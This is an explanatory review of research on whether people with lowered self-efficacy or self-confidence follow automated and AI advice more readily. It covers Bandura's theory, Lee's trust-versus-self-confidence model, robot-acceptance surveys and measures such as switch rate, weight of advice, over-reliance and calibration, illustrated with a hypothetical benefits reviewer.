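# How lowered self-efficacy affects people's willingness to follow automated advice

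## Self-efficacy, self-confidence, trust and reliance

Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can do a given kind of task. Psychologists have used the concept since the 1970s. Researchers who study automation, AI advisers and robots ask whether people with low self-efficacy follow a machine's recommendation more readily, and whether they do so even when it is wrong. The answer matters wherever people rely on a reviewer to catch an AI system's mistakes. A reviewer is a person who must approve, change or reject the system's recommendation.

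A hypothetical reviewer in a benefits office makes the final decision on claims after an AI system recommends granting or refusing them. One morning she overrules the system four times, and her supervisor sends three of those files back as mistakes. In the next file, the system recommends refusal. She reads the medical evidence and thinks the claimant qualifies, but she approves the refusal anyway.

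The office will record an approval, just as it would if she had agreed. There are several possible reasons for her approval. She may have concluded over the morning that she is not very good at this work. She may still think she is good at it but find this file unclear. She may think more highly of the system because it was right three times when she was wrong. Or she may just not want her supervisor to return a fourth file. Researchers have separate names for most of these reasons, but do not always distinguish between them.

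### Bandura's account of self-efficacy

The psychologist Albert Bandura (1977), in *Self-efficacy*, defined an efficacy expectation as "the conviction that one can successfully execute the behavior required to produce the outcomes". He distinguished this from an outcome expectation, the belief that a certain behaviour would lead to a certain result. The reviewer might be sure that a careful reading of the medical evidence would settle the claim, but doubt that she can do the reading. On Bandura's account, her belief in the value of the reading would then have little effect on what she does.

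Bandura was trying to explain why some treatments for phobias work better than others. He argued that people avoid situations they think exceed their abilities, and that when they do enter them, their self-efficacy affects how hard they try and how long they persist. Skill and incentive also matter, because belief does not make up for a missing ability and people leave many things undone that they know they could do. *Self-efficacy mechanism in human agency* (Bandura, 1982) adds that people who judge themselves incapable dwell on their deficiencies and imagine the difficulties as larger than they are, which draws their attention away from the task.

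Self-efficacy comes from four sources. People's own past performance is especially influential. Successes raise self-efficacy and repeated failures lower it, particularly when the failures come early. People also learn from watching others do the task, from what others tell them about their ability, and from their own bodily and emotional state, so they may take a racing heart as a sign that they aren't coping. Bandura supported his emphasis on direct experience with comparisons of phobia treatments, in which patients who faced what they feared in graded steps changed more than patients who only imagined it.

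Bandura's remark about early failures suggests that three returned files should lower self-efficacy more in a reviewer in her second week than in one with ten years of good decisions behind her. He also held that self-efficacy varies in magnitude (whether it covers only the easy versions of a task or the hard ones too), generality (how far it spreads to other tasks) and strength (how much contrary experience it withstands). A single question such as "how good are you at this job?" does not separate these. He complained that researchers in his own field asked broad questions like this, and only once, so the answers mixed in hope, wishful thinking and faith in the therapist.

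This theory of self-efficacy describes how people cope with things they fear. A phobic patient can approach the feared thing or avoid it, but a reviewer can also accept an answer that somebody else has already written. Whether self-doubt makes reviewers more likely to do this has to be tested in experiments with machines.

### Keeping the terms apart

Self-confidence, in the narrow sense, is a person's estimate of how likely their own answer to a particular case is to be right. *Believing vs. Achieving* (Spitzer and Holstein, 2026) makes much the same distinction between efficacy, which concerns capability, and confidence, which concerns the chance that a specific decision is correct. Either can be high when the other is low. An experienced reviewer can be unsure about a badly documented claim, and a novice can be quite sure about an easy one. Calibration is how closely a person's confidence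 matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated reviewer is right on about 80% of the files where she feels 80% sure.

Trust is a person's expectation that the machine will perform well. Some definitions, such as Spitzer and Holstein's, also include a willingness to depend on the machine, but leaving that out separates trust more clearly from behaviour. Reliance is the behaviour of adopting the machine's recommendation or handing it the task. Over-reliance means following a recommendation that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without adequate checking.

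Trust alone does not determine whether a person relies on a system. The reviewer can think the system is very good but overrule it because she thinks her own judgment is better. She can also think poorly of it and still approve its recommendation because it is late in the day or she dreads another correction.

Published papers use these terms more loosely. Spitzer and Holstein devote a table to separating efficacy from confidence, but their abstract still describes general efficacy beliefs as people's "confidence in their own abilities". Self-efficacy questionnaires also often ask respondents whether they are "confident". Suppose one team asks participants before the task how able they are, and finds that those who feel less able follow the machine's advice no more than the others. Another team asks for a confidence rating after every answer, and finds that people mostly abandon the answers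 they were least sure of. Both findings can be true, because people might give up the answers they are least sure of however they rate their general ability. But if both papers have "low self-confidence" in the title, readers will think the findings conflict. A third team that measured only trust would not know whether participants followed the advice.

### What "lowered" can mean

The word "lowered" causes a similar problem, since it can describe a lasting trait, a recent drop, or doubt about one case.

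Some people consistently rate themselves low at a task for years. Researchers can measure this trait but cannot assign it to people. So if low scorers follow a machine's advice more often, that could always be because they are worse at the task, in which case following the advice may be sensible.

A recent drop in self-efficacy, by contrast, has a specific cause, such as a run of mistakes, a harsh supervisor, or an experimenter who tells randomly chosen participants that they did badly. Because the choice is random, participants who are told this and those who are not have the same skill on average but different beliefs about it. Such experiments provide by far the best grounds for saying that self-doubt causes reliance, as long as the bad news does not also change something else, such as participants' mood or their opinion of the machine. A recent drop is also the sense of lowered self-efficacy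 closest to the benefits office. Short experiments do not show how long such a drop lasts outside the session.

A reviewer can have low confidence on one hard file without having lowered self-efficacy, since she may be certain about the next. Deferring to the system on hard files can be reasonable if the system does well on them. But if the system also does poorly on them, her doubt leads her to rely on its advice where it is least accurate.

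### Confidence in using robots is a different belief

In surveys, people with higher robot-use self-efficacy, meaning confidence that they can operate a robot, are more willing to accept robots. This seems to conflict with the idea that lower self-efficacy makes people more willing to follow automated advice, but the surveys don't measure people's confidence in their ability to do the work that the robot would help with.

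*Robot use self-efficacy in healthcare work (RUSH)* (Turja, Rantanen and Oksanen, 2019) introduced a scale that measures care workers' confidence in using robots. Workers rate six statements from 1 (totally disagree) to 5 (totally agree). One reads "I'm confident in my ability to learn simple programming of care robots", with a condition about training. None of the statements is about nursing ability. The team tested the scale on about 4,200 Finnish care workers in 2016 and compared a three-statement version with general self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can handle whatever comes up. The two were only modestly correlated, and the team concluded that they are separate.

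Later surveys link higher self-efficacy to greater openness to robots. Turja, Taipale and colleagues (2020) surveyed 3,800 Finnish care workers and found that those with higher self-efficacy were more ready for robots. In *The introduction of care robots as a leadership challenge in home care*, Rantanen, Leppälahti and Coco (2021) surveyed home-care staff in five Finnish municipalities. Self-efficacy with care robots had a correlation of 0.77 with the intention to introduce them, compared with 0.62 for attitudes to robots and 0.51 for the perceived views of colleagues and other people who mattered to the respondent.

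A correlation of 0.77 is very high for this kind of research, and some of it probably comes from the method. The same people filled in both scales in one sitting, and "I could learn to use this" is close in meaning to "I intend to use this". Only 162 of the 1,128 staff covered by the survey took part, and they may have been keener on robots than the rest. The self-efficacy scale has had little testing. A 2024 review, *Instruments for Measuring Psychological Dimensions in Human-Robot Interaction*, rates its internal consistency as sufficient, meaning that answers to its statements tend to agree with one another, but finds most of its correlations with related scales too weak to show that it measures what it is meant to.

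Marmor, Leoste and Heidmets (2026), in *Guide robots' acceptance in organizations*, surveyed people in Estonia about robots that lead visitors around buildings. Robot self-efficacy was higher in people who had used robots before, and lower in everyday use than in guided demonstrations. The researchers did not assign people to the two settings at random, and they call the survey exploratory.

People who doubt their ability to do a task should be more willing to use automation, whereas doubt about their ability to operate it should make them less willing. A nurse who believes she can operate a robot has one less obstacle to using it, but she also has less reason to use it if she believes she can do the job well without it. In *Affective Attitudes Toward Robots at Work*, Savela, Latikka and colleagues (2022) followed 830 Finnish workers through four survey waves between 2019 and 2021. They measured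 robot-use self-efficacy and also professional efficacy, with statements such as "In my opinion I am good at my job." Workers with higher robot-use self-efficacy felt more comfortable about robots at work, while workers with higher professional efficacy felt less comfortable.

That is the expected pattern, but it is weak evidence about following advice. The survey asked how people would feel about having a robot as equipment or as a colleague, and nobody had to accept or reject a recommendation. Savela and colleagues had predicted the professional-efficacy result for a different reason, which was that workers who are content with their jobs may see a robot as a threat. The result also comes from comparing different workers, so it cannot show what happens when one worker's belief in her own ability falls.

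Someone running a review process could read that self-efficacy increases acceptance and draw the wrong lesson. Training the benefits reviewer on the software might well make her happier to use it, but it would not obviously make her more confident in her reading of a medical file.

### Answer, advice, answer

To see whether self-doubt changes what people do, researchers need to know what a person would have decided without the machine. The usual experiment therefore has participants answer each case twice. They answer first on their own, often rating how sure they are, and then again after seeing the machine's answer, when they can keep or change their first answer.

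Where the participant and the machine agreed from the start, a second answer that matches the machine's is no sign of reliance, so the disagreements carry most of the information. The switch rate is the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the machine's answer (some papers call it the acceptance rate). For numerical judgments the corresponding measure is the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves towards the advice as a fraction of the distance:

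weight of advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 55 has moved 15 of the 20 points towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.75. The experimenter knows the correct answers, so she can also separate the switches that corrected a mistake from those that introduced one.

Delegation experiments such as Spitzer and Holstein's don't produce a pair of answers to compare, because participants choose whether to do a case themselves or give it to the AI. The two-answer procedure is also artificial, since it makes people commit to an answer before they see the advice, whereas in many workplaces the recommendation is on the screen from the beginning. People may defend an answer they have already recorded, so switch rates from the laboratory may understate how much people follow machines at work.

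Human oversight depends on whether reviewers can yield when the system is right and hold firm when it is wrong. Suppose a benefits system handles 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer working alone would decide 70 of those 100 correctly, but would make mistakes on 90 of the 900 claims the system got right, so she disagrees with the system 160 times. If she always yields, all 100 of the system's errors remain. If she never yields, she corrects 70 errors but adds 90, leaving 120, which is worse than having no reviewer. If she yields half the time at random, about 110 errors remain. If she could hold firm on the 70 and yield on the 90, only 30 would remain.

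The reviewer's second answer has to depend on what is in the file. She can take the machine's answer into account, and a reviewer who never changes her mind is no use. But she can't tell from a bad morning which of the 160 disagreements she is wrong about. If it makes her give way more often on all of them, she drops some of her own mistakes but also lets through errors she had already spotted. Her doubt improves the review only to the extent that it is stronger on the 90 files where she is wrong than on the 70 where she is right.

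## How self-doubt leads people to follow a machine

The simplest explanation is that people rely on whichever they trust more, the machine or themselves. A reviewer who loses confidence in her own judgment can therefore start following a system more often, even if she trusts it no more than before. The idea comes from experiments in the early 1990s by John Lee, then a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, and his supervisor Neville Moray.

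### Comparing trust with self-confidence

Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, had people run a simulated pasteurization plant. Operators could use its three automatic controllers or take over by hand. Some faults were brief and others continued. Operators rated their trust in the controllers and their self-confidence in controlling the plant manually. The self-confidence rating is about a general ability, so it is closer to self-efficacy than to confidence in a particular answer.

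In the first of Lee's four experiments, faults affected trust gradually, over several trials. In the second, trust and self-confidence together matched the operators' choices between automatic and manual control. The third repeated the result with different faults. Lee's model was a time series, meaning that it predicted what an operator did now partly from what had happened before. A simplified version is:

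use of automation now = a × (use on the previous trial) + b × (trust − self-confidence) + the operator's own leaning + chance

The middle term is trust minus self-confidence. An operator moves towards automatic control when her trust in the automation exceeds her self-confidence, and towards manual control when her self-confidence is higher. The first term is inertia, the tendency to stay in the current mode. Suppose an operator rates her trust at 6 out of 10 and her self-confidence at 5. Without inertia, she would use the automatic controller, but if she is already working by hand, she may continue because a one-point difference isn't enough to make her switch. The third term covers individual preferences for one mode, which Lee found matched the operators' general attitudes to automation.

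Lee's model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers. This very close fit is partly due to inertia and personal leanings, since a person who worked by hand on the last trial will probably do so on the next. The percentages therefore don't measure the effect of self-doubt alone.

Operators' behavior before serious accidents fits the rule less well. *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) describes disturbances that made the plant harder to control by hand. Very few operators switched to automatic control, even when staying in manual led to a catastrophic failure, although struggling with manual control should have lowered their confidence and led them to turn to the machine. Operators did switch to manual when faults made automatic control impossible. The struggling operators may never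 have lost confidence, or they may have lost too little to overcome their habit of working by hand.

*Understanding Is Key*, a 2018 paper on trust in a real-world automation system, describes the pasteurization research differently. It reports that participants turned to automation when they could not manage the plant themselves, even though the automation was unreliable. Lee and Moray's account of their own operators deserves more weight than this second-hand summary. Even so, people who are doing badly may not always hand over to a machine.

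### The same rule for a single case

The plant operators chose a mode of control for a process that ran continuously. A reviewer decides file by file, so for AI advice the comparison has to apply to each case:

keep your own answer if c ≥ t; otherwise take the machine's

Here c is the person's confidence that her own answer is right, and t is a threshold. General self-doubt can lower c, because a reviewer who has just lost faith in her ability may feel less sure of her conclusion even when the evidence is the same.

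For a yes-or-no decision there is a natural value for t. Say the person is right with probability c, the machine is right with probability r, and they make their mistakes independently. If they disagree, one of two things has happened:

- the person is right and the machine is wrong, with probability c × (1 − r)
- the machine is right and the person is wrong, with probability (1 − c) × r

The first is more likely than the second exactly when c is greater than r, so someone who only wants to be right as often as possible should set her threshold at r. She doesn't know r, so she has to use her estimate of it, which is her trust in the machine. This is the trust minus self-confidence rule again, with confidence in one answer in place of a belief about general ability. If the machine tends to make more errors on the files she finds hard, r is lower on those files and her threshold should be lower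 too.

Suppose the benefits reviewer believes, correctly, that the system is right on 80% of files. She disagrees with it on three files, and she is ten points less confident in each of her answers than she would have been before her supervisor sent back her earlier decisions.

| File | Confidence before | Choice before | Confidence after | Choice after | Chance she is right, if the earlier confidence was accurate |
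|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Her own | 85% | Her own | 83% |
| B | 85% | Her own | 75% | The system's | 59% |
| C | 70% | The system's | 60% | The system's | 37% |

Only her decision on file B changes, although the system is the same. A drop in confidence changes her decision only on files where she was a little above the threshold. On the others, she was either very sure of her own judgment or would have followed the system anyway.

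The last column accounts for the system's disagreement with her, which is some evidence that she is wrong. If her earlier confidence was well calibrated, she is right on 59% of files like B and loses accuracy by deferring to the system on them. But if she was overconfident and 75% is the accurate figure, she is right on only 43% of such files, and her new doubt improves her decisions.

Her approval of file B doesn't prove that she lost confidence, either. She would have made the same three choices if the corrections hadn't changed her confidence in herself but had raised her estimate of the system's accuracy from 80% to 90%. To find out what changed, someone would have to ask her how much she trusts her own judgment and how accurate she thinks the system is.

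### Does self-confidence predict what people do?

If the rule is right, people should rely on a machine more when they trust it more, and less when they are more confident in themselves. The evidence that self-confidence reduces reliance is mixed.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, had 80 students act as quality inspectors, judging whether products were faulty from the length of vertical bars in pictures. The students first worked alone and were right roughly 80% of the time. They then worked with an alarm system that displayed "Pass" or "Sort out" under each picture. These cues were right 90% of the time for half the students and 70% of the time for the other half. Everyone received feedback during training. Afterwards, half the students in each group still learned after every decision whether they had been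 right.

The students used five-point scales to rate their confidence in their decisions after the block they did alone, and their trust in the system after practising with it. The less confident students did not follow the system any more than the others. Trust had a correlation of 0.31 with following the "Pass" cue, but no significant correlation with following "Sort out".

The averages didn't fit the rule well either. Students rated their self-confidence at 3.48, the better system at 3.35 and the worse one at 2.53. Under the rule, those with the worse system should have ignored it, but they followed it to some extent and did worse than they had alone. Those who had the better system and got no further feedback didn't do significantly better, in the statistical sense, than they had alone, although they could have done much better by always following it.

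Wiczorek and Meyer expected feedback to make people use the better system more, either by correcting overconfidence or by raising trust. People did follow the system more when they got feedback, and with the better system they also made better decisions. But their confidence in their unaided work was almost the same with feedback (3.45) as without (3.40). In the later block, confidence was higher with feedback, though by then students were rating decisions they had made with the system's help. Wiczorek and Meyer write in the abstract that feedback also increased trust, but their analysis found no significant effect on it. They concluded that people don't decide whether to follow the system by comparing their trust in it with their confidence in themselves. They suggested that people treat the system as a teammate, and so feel they should both take some of its advice and contribute something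 themselves.

This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment is a weak test of what self-doubt does, because nothing in it lowered the students' confidence. A single confidence rating for a block of 60 decisions also hides differences between pictures. A student who is confident overall may be close to guessing on a few pictures, and on those she should follow even a system that is right 70% of the time. Some use of the worse system is therefore consistent with students deciding case by case whether they were confident enough to ignore it, although they followed it more than they should have.

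Patton (2023) found in the dissertation *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* that less confident people used automation more. In its three experiments, participants decided whether to turn automation on. In the first, about 150 undergraduates dispatched trucks as the trucks filled up, while also matching barcodes. They had two chances to turn on an alert for full trucks. Those who never turned it on were the most self-confident, and those who turned it on both times were the least confident.

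In the other two experiments, people recruited online tried to spot a hostile ship among several moving ships and could use an aid that highlighted suspects. The correlation between trust minus self-confidence and use of the aid was 0.27 in the second experiment, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and 0.32 in the third, where the difference between the two ratings accounted for about 10% of the variation in use. In the third experiment, the correlation with use was nearly as strong for self-confidence alone, at −0.28, but only 0.12 for trust alone.

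Ten per cent is far below Lee's figures. Lee followed the same operators from trial to trial and included their leanings in his model, whereas Patton's correlations mostly compare different people, who may use a rating scale differently.

Patton's participants also seem to have responded more to how able they felt than to how well they were doing. In the first experiment, harder barcodes made them perform worse, but their self-confidence did not fall significantly and they did not turn the alert on more often. In the second, people's accuracy without the aid had practically no correlation with how much they used it. In the third, self-confidence was clearly lower with 15 ships on the screen than with two, and people used the aid 78% of the time with 15 ships, compared with 45% with two.

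Patton asked for the ratings after participants had made their choices. People who have just used an aid may feel less able to manage without it, or may give ratings that make their choice look sensible. So the experiments show that self-doubt is associated with using automation, but they can't show that self-doubt caused people to use it. The self-confidence question was again about general ability. In the third experiment, answers to it correlated at 0.89 with answers to a question about self-efficacy.

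Patton also studied a different behaviour from Wiczorek and Meyer. As Patton points out, choosing to turn automation on is not the same as following automation that is always there. Someone who doubts herself may want to see the machine's answer without having decided to accept it. Most reviewers of AI recommendations can't choose whether to see the recommendation, because it is already on the screen. Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment is closer to their situation, so its failure to find an effect of confidence is more of a worry for the theory.

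### Self-confidence and judging the machine

The rule treats trust and self-confidence as separate quantities, but people may need some confidence in themselves to judge a machine properly. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, asked participants whether each of 300 images contained more blue or more orange. The task was hard because the colours were in a ratio of 51 to 49. An automated aid gave its recommendation first. Its reliability rose from 50% to 100% during the session for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

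Trust fell in both groups, including the one whose aid was improving. (In a second experiment the aid started at 70%, and trust rose as it improved.) But the aid's reliability influenced trust more when participants were more self-confident. Their trust was better matched to the aid's reliability, not simply higher or lower.

One possible reason is that the participants received no feedback, so they could check the aid only against their own judgment. A person who is fairly sure that an image is blue has reason to doubt the aid when it labels the image orange. If she doubts her own judgment, she can't tell whether she or the aid is wrong. Self-doubt would then make her both more likely to defer to the aid and less likely to notice that it has got worse. Rittenberg and colleagues measured self-confidence but did not change it, so people who were better at the task may also have been both more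 confident and better at judging the aid.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, measured directly how much people used an automated aid, rather than inferring it from how well they performed. The 80 participants answered before and after seeing the aid's recommendation. The rate at which they switched answers rose by about two percentage points per block of 50 images when the aid was improving, and fell by about three when it was getting worse. Neither trend was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two groups was. Average ratings of trust and self-confidence hardly changed.

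The rule could still hold if people switch whenever their confidence in a particular answer falls below a threshold, even though reliance changed while the two things that are supposed to control it, people's general opinions of the aid and of themselves, stayed the same. A highly reliable aid disagrees with people mainly on images they have got wrong, and they were probably less sure of those answers. More of the disagreements then fall below the threshold, so people switch more often. Holland and colleagues did not ask how sure participants were about each image, so their data can't show whether this happened. They also excluded people whose first answers were right less than 56.7% of the time, because they thought these people probably weren't paying attention. On such a hard task, this may have removed some of the people with most reason to doubt themselves.

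Lack of feedback doesn't fully explain the flat ratings. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, used a similar task and gave participants the correct answer after every image. Trust and self-confidence still did not change with the aid's reliability. People who started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout, even as it got worse, and their performance declined along with the aid's.

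### Other reasons for giving way

People can also follow a machine for reasons that have little to do with self-doubt. In their research review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) treat workload and self-confidence as separate influences on whether people use automation. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) notes that people often rely on flawed automation to save mental effort for other tasks.

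If reviewers follow the machine to save effort, a reviewer with a long queue should approve more of its recommendations and spend less time on each file, even if she feels as capable as ever. A reviewer who doubts herself might instead read the file twice and still approve the recommendation. The two explanations overlap because, according to Bandura, people who doubt their ability also tend to give up sooner.

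Patton's results only partly support the effort explanation. Making the barcode task harder did not lead people to turn on the truck alert. In the third experiment, people used the aid more when there were more ships, even after Patton controlled for their self-confidence, but their own ratings of workload did not predict use. Lee and See also point out that operators may not use automation if engaging it takes more effort than it is worth.

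Avoiding responsibility is different from self-doubt, because a reviewer may be fairly sure the system is wrong and still not want to be the one who overruled it. Suppose a mistake after overruling the system causes her three times as much trouble as a mistake after approving its recommendation. She should then overrule it only if there is at least a 75% chance that she is right and it is wrong. Using the earlier confidence figures in the table, she would keep her own answer on file A, where that chance is 83%, and follow the system on file B, where it is 59%. She made the same choices after losing confidence, but here she is still 85% confident in her answer to file B.

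Training that raised this reviewer's confidence would do little unless it made her extremely sure. If responsibility is the reason for her approvals, they should change when her office changes who is held responsible for mistakes, or when it starts sending back wrongful approvals as often as wrongful overrulings.

Wiczorek and Meyer discuss mixed evidence on responsibility. They cite research by Harvey and Fischer in which participants took more advice from other people when the task was important, perhaps to share the responsibility. But they also cite an experiment with automation in which people did more of the work themselves when the risk was higher. In Harvey and Fischer's research, even experts accepted about 20% of the advice they got from novices. The experts probably didn't think the novices knew better, so they probably accepted some of the advice because they were reluctant to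 reject help outright. If people feel the same reluctance towards machines, they will sometimes follow a poor system however confident they are in their own judgment.

Finally, a reviewer may follow a recommendation because disagreeing makes her anxious and approving brings relief. Anxiety from any source should then make her approve more often, even if it comes from an argument at home that doesn't affect her ability to read medical evidence. Once she calms down, she should approve less often, even if she has learned nothing new about her ability. This effect is difficult to separate from self-doubt because, as Bandura argued, people take their own nervousness as a sign that they can't cope. Experiments on anxiety and advice therefore need to measure confidence as well. If relief drives the approvals, anxious people should follow recommendations more often than calm people who are equally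 confident in their answers.

If self-doubt leads people to follow a machine, telling randomly chosen reviewers that they did badly on a test should lower their confidence in later answers and make them switch to the machine's answer more often, even if their workload, the rules about blame and their mood stay the same. Most of the extra switches should come on cases like file B, where reviewers would otherwise have been just confident enough to keep their own answer.

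## How to measure the effect and tell justified reliance from unjustified

Most of a reviewer's approvals don't show whether she relies on the system, because she would have made the same decision alone. In the earlier example of 1,000 benefits claims, the reviewer, working alone, disagreed with the system on 160. If she never gave way, she would still approve 84% of its recommendations. An approval rate of 93% would mean that she gave way in a little over half of the disagreements, which is less deference than the rate may suggest.

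### Counting the disagreements

Suppose she gave way on 88 of the 160 files:

| | Adopted the system's answer | Kept her own answer |
|---|---|---|
| System right, her first answer wrong (90 files) | 60 | 30 |
| System wrong, her first answer right (70 files) | 28 | 42 |

In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), the names for these outcomes are correct AI reliance (60), incorrect self-reliance (30), over-reliance (28) and correct self-reliance (42). Three rates follow from them:

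- switch rate = recommendations adopted / all disagreements = 88/160 = 55%
- over-reliance rate = wrong recommendations adopted / disagreements where the machine was wrong = 28/70 = 40%
- under-reliance rate = right recommendations rejected / disagreements where the machine was right = 30/90 = 33%

The switch rate measures how readily she switches to the system's recommendation, but not whether she switches on the right files. This reviewer leaves 88 errors, including 30 files that she and the system both got wrong. Another reviewer could have the same switch rate by adopting all 70 wrong recommendations and only 18 of the right ones, which would leave 172 errors.

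The other two rates are only useful together, because a reviewer can reach zero under-reliance by approving everything and zero over-reliance by always keeping her own answer. Some researchers report the complements of these rates. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, use relative AI reliance (60/90 here), which is one minus the under-reliance rate, and relative self-reliance (42/70 here), which is one minus the over-reliance rate.

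Papers also differ in what they divide by to get an over-reliance rate. The definition in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) gives the 40% above. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, gives a formula that divides by all disagreements, which would make the rate 17.5%. It also describes an older approach that counts every wrong recommendation the person ends up accepting, even if she agreed with it from the start. That adds the 30 files that both she and the system got wrong, for a rate of 58%. For research on self-doubt, 40% is the most useful figure because it covers only files where she had the right answer and could have given it up.

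Measuring this rate takes many cases. If a person is right 70% of the time, the machine is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the person's initial answer will be right and the machine's advice wrong in only 14% of cases, or about three in a session of 20. Researchers therefore have to pool participants or choose cases on which the machine errs more often.

### Weight of advice and calibration

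A switch rate doesn't distinguish a person who nearly changed her mind from one who never considered it. For numerical judgments, the weight of advice also captures partial movement toward the advice. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, report that people in early experiments mostly gave other people's advice a weight of 0.2 to 0.3, while participants in one later series gave algorithms' advice a weight of 0.35 to 0.45. In their own experiment, family doctors estimated the cancer risk of hypothetical patients and, on average, gave a risk calculator about as much weight as their own judgment.

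People often treat a weight below 0.5 as a sign of stubbornness, but 0.5 is only the right weight if the adviser is as accurate as the person. If neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the best weight is:

best weight = person's error variance / (person's error variance + machine's error variance)

Variance is the average squared error. If the person's typical error is twice the machine's, her variance is four times as large, and she should give the advice a weight of 0.8.

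The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and erratic when the two are close. An average can also mislead. If half the participants ignore the advice and half adopt it completely, the average weight is 0.5, although nobody compromised. In some earlier research, people gave less weight to advice further from their first estimate. If self-doubting people make worse first estimates, the advice they receive will tend to be further away, which could hide an effect of self-doubt. In Pálfi and colleagues' study, doctors did not give substantially less weight to more distant advice. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix has its fraction upside down, so people who barely changed their estimates would get the highest scores.

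None of these measures shows how sure the person was. Researchers who ask for a percentage with each first answer can calculate calibration:

calibration error = the sum, over confidence levels, of (share of answers at that level) × |stated confidence − share right|

A reviewer might be 90% sure on 100 files and get 80 right, then be 60% sure on another 100 and get 70 right. Her calibration error is 10 points, because she is overconfident by 10 points in the first group and underconfident by 10 in the second. Comparing her average confidence with her overall accuracy would miss this error, since both are 75%. Researchers can't calculate calibration error from five-point scales such as Wiczorek and Meyer's, because a rating of 4 doesn't correspond to any percentage.

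People can be well calibrated and still decide poorly when to defer. Someone who reports 75% confidence on every file and is right on 75% of them has no calibration error, but her ratings don't help her choose which disagreements with the automated advice to concede.

### When deferring is justified

Following a wrong recommendation counts as over-reliance, but it can still be a sensible decision. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure, she should follow the AI, and that decision is still reasonable in the rare case where the AI is wrong. They distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the recommendation was right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. They prefer the strategy-graded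 standard. Under the outcome-graded standard, following the same advice on two identical loan applications could be appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other, just because one borrower later defaulted.

To apply the second standard, a researcher needs to know h, the probability that the person is right when working alone, and m, the probability that the machine is right on the same kind of case. For a choice between two answers with independent errors, the reasoning behind the rule for a single file then gives, when they disagree:

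chance that the machine is right = m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)]

The machine is right in more than half of disagreements only if its accuracy, m, is greater than the person's, h. This is the same comparison as in the rule for a single file, but here h and m are rates that a researcher can estimate by counting. If h is 0.70 and m is 0.80, the machine is right in 63% of disagreements. A person who can't tell which disagreements those are should always defer, even though she will give up a correct answer in the other 37%.

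If she instead gives way in a share s of disagreements, without regard to who is right, then:

final accuracy = mh + s·m(1 − h) + (1 − s)·h(1 − m)

The three terms are the cases she and the machine both get right, her own wrong answers that she abandons, and her own right answers that she keeps. The formula simplifies to h + s(m − h), so her final accuracy always lies between her unaided accuracy and the machine's. If self-doubt makes her switch more often but no more selectively, her final accuracy rises when the machine is more accurate than she is and falls when it is less accurate.

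Errors are rarely independent in practice, since some files are hard for everyone, but it is still right to compare m and h. In the benefits example, the system is right on 900 files and the reviewer on 880, a difference of 20. Among the files where they disagree, the system is right on 90 and the reviewer on 70, which is also a difference of 20. Overlapping errors reduce the number of disagreements but don't change this difference.

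It matters more that h and m describe the cases in question. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can fail in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. Similarly, a reviewer might do better than the system on rare illnesses and worse on everything else, in which case neither always deferring nor never deferring is best.

A measure of reliance should separate following the AI too often from following it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, do this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always picks the answer with the better expected result. They then calculate how well this decision-maker would do if she had to follow the AI as often as the real person did. The reliance loss is how much worse she does under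 this restriction, and the discrimination loss is the remaining gap between her restricted result and the real person's.

In the benefits example, a reviewer who gives way at random in half the disagreements leaves 110 errors. If the evidence in each file is enough to settle the disagreement, an ideal reviewer would leave 30, or 40 if they had to give way in exactly half. So 10 of the 80 avoidable errors come from giving way at the wrong rate, and the other 70 come from giving way on the wrong files.

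Guo and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by also considering their judgments. In a task like that, anything that makes people more compliant, including self-doubt, will probably improve their accuracy.

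If an AI is right more often than wrong, people can score better on some measures of appropriate reliance just by following it more. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But there was no evidence that the explanations affected people differently when the AI was right and when it was wrong, and people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%).

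### Self-confidence in stock predictions

In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) measured switch rates at different levels of confidence. They gave 121 people in the UK short summaries of companies' earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with analysts. Each person made 20 predictions about whether a company's share price would rise or fall over three days.

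Participants answered on a slider from −100 (fall) to 100 (rise), and the distance from zero measured their confidence. They then saw the AI's prediction, with a label giving its accuracy as 51% or 80%, and set the slider again. The researchers chose the label at random for each prediction. They classed answers above the median distance as high-confidence and the rest as low-confidence.

| Share of disagreements in which people switched | Low-confidence answers | High-confidence answers |
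|---|---|---|
| All | 42.3% | 23.2% |
| AI labelled 51% accurate | 39.8% | 16.0% |
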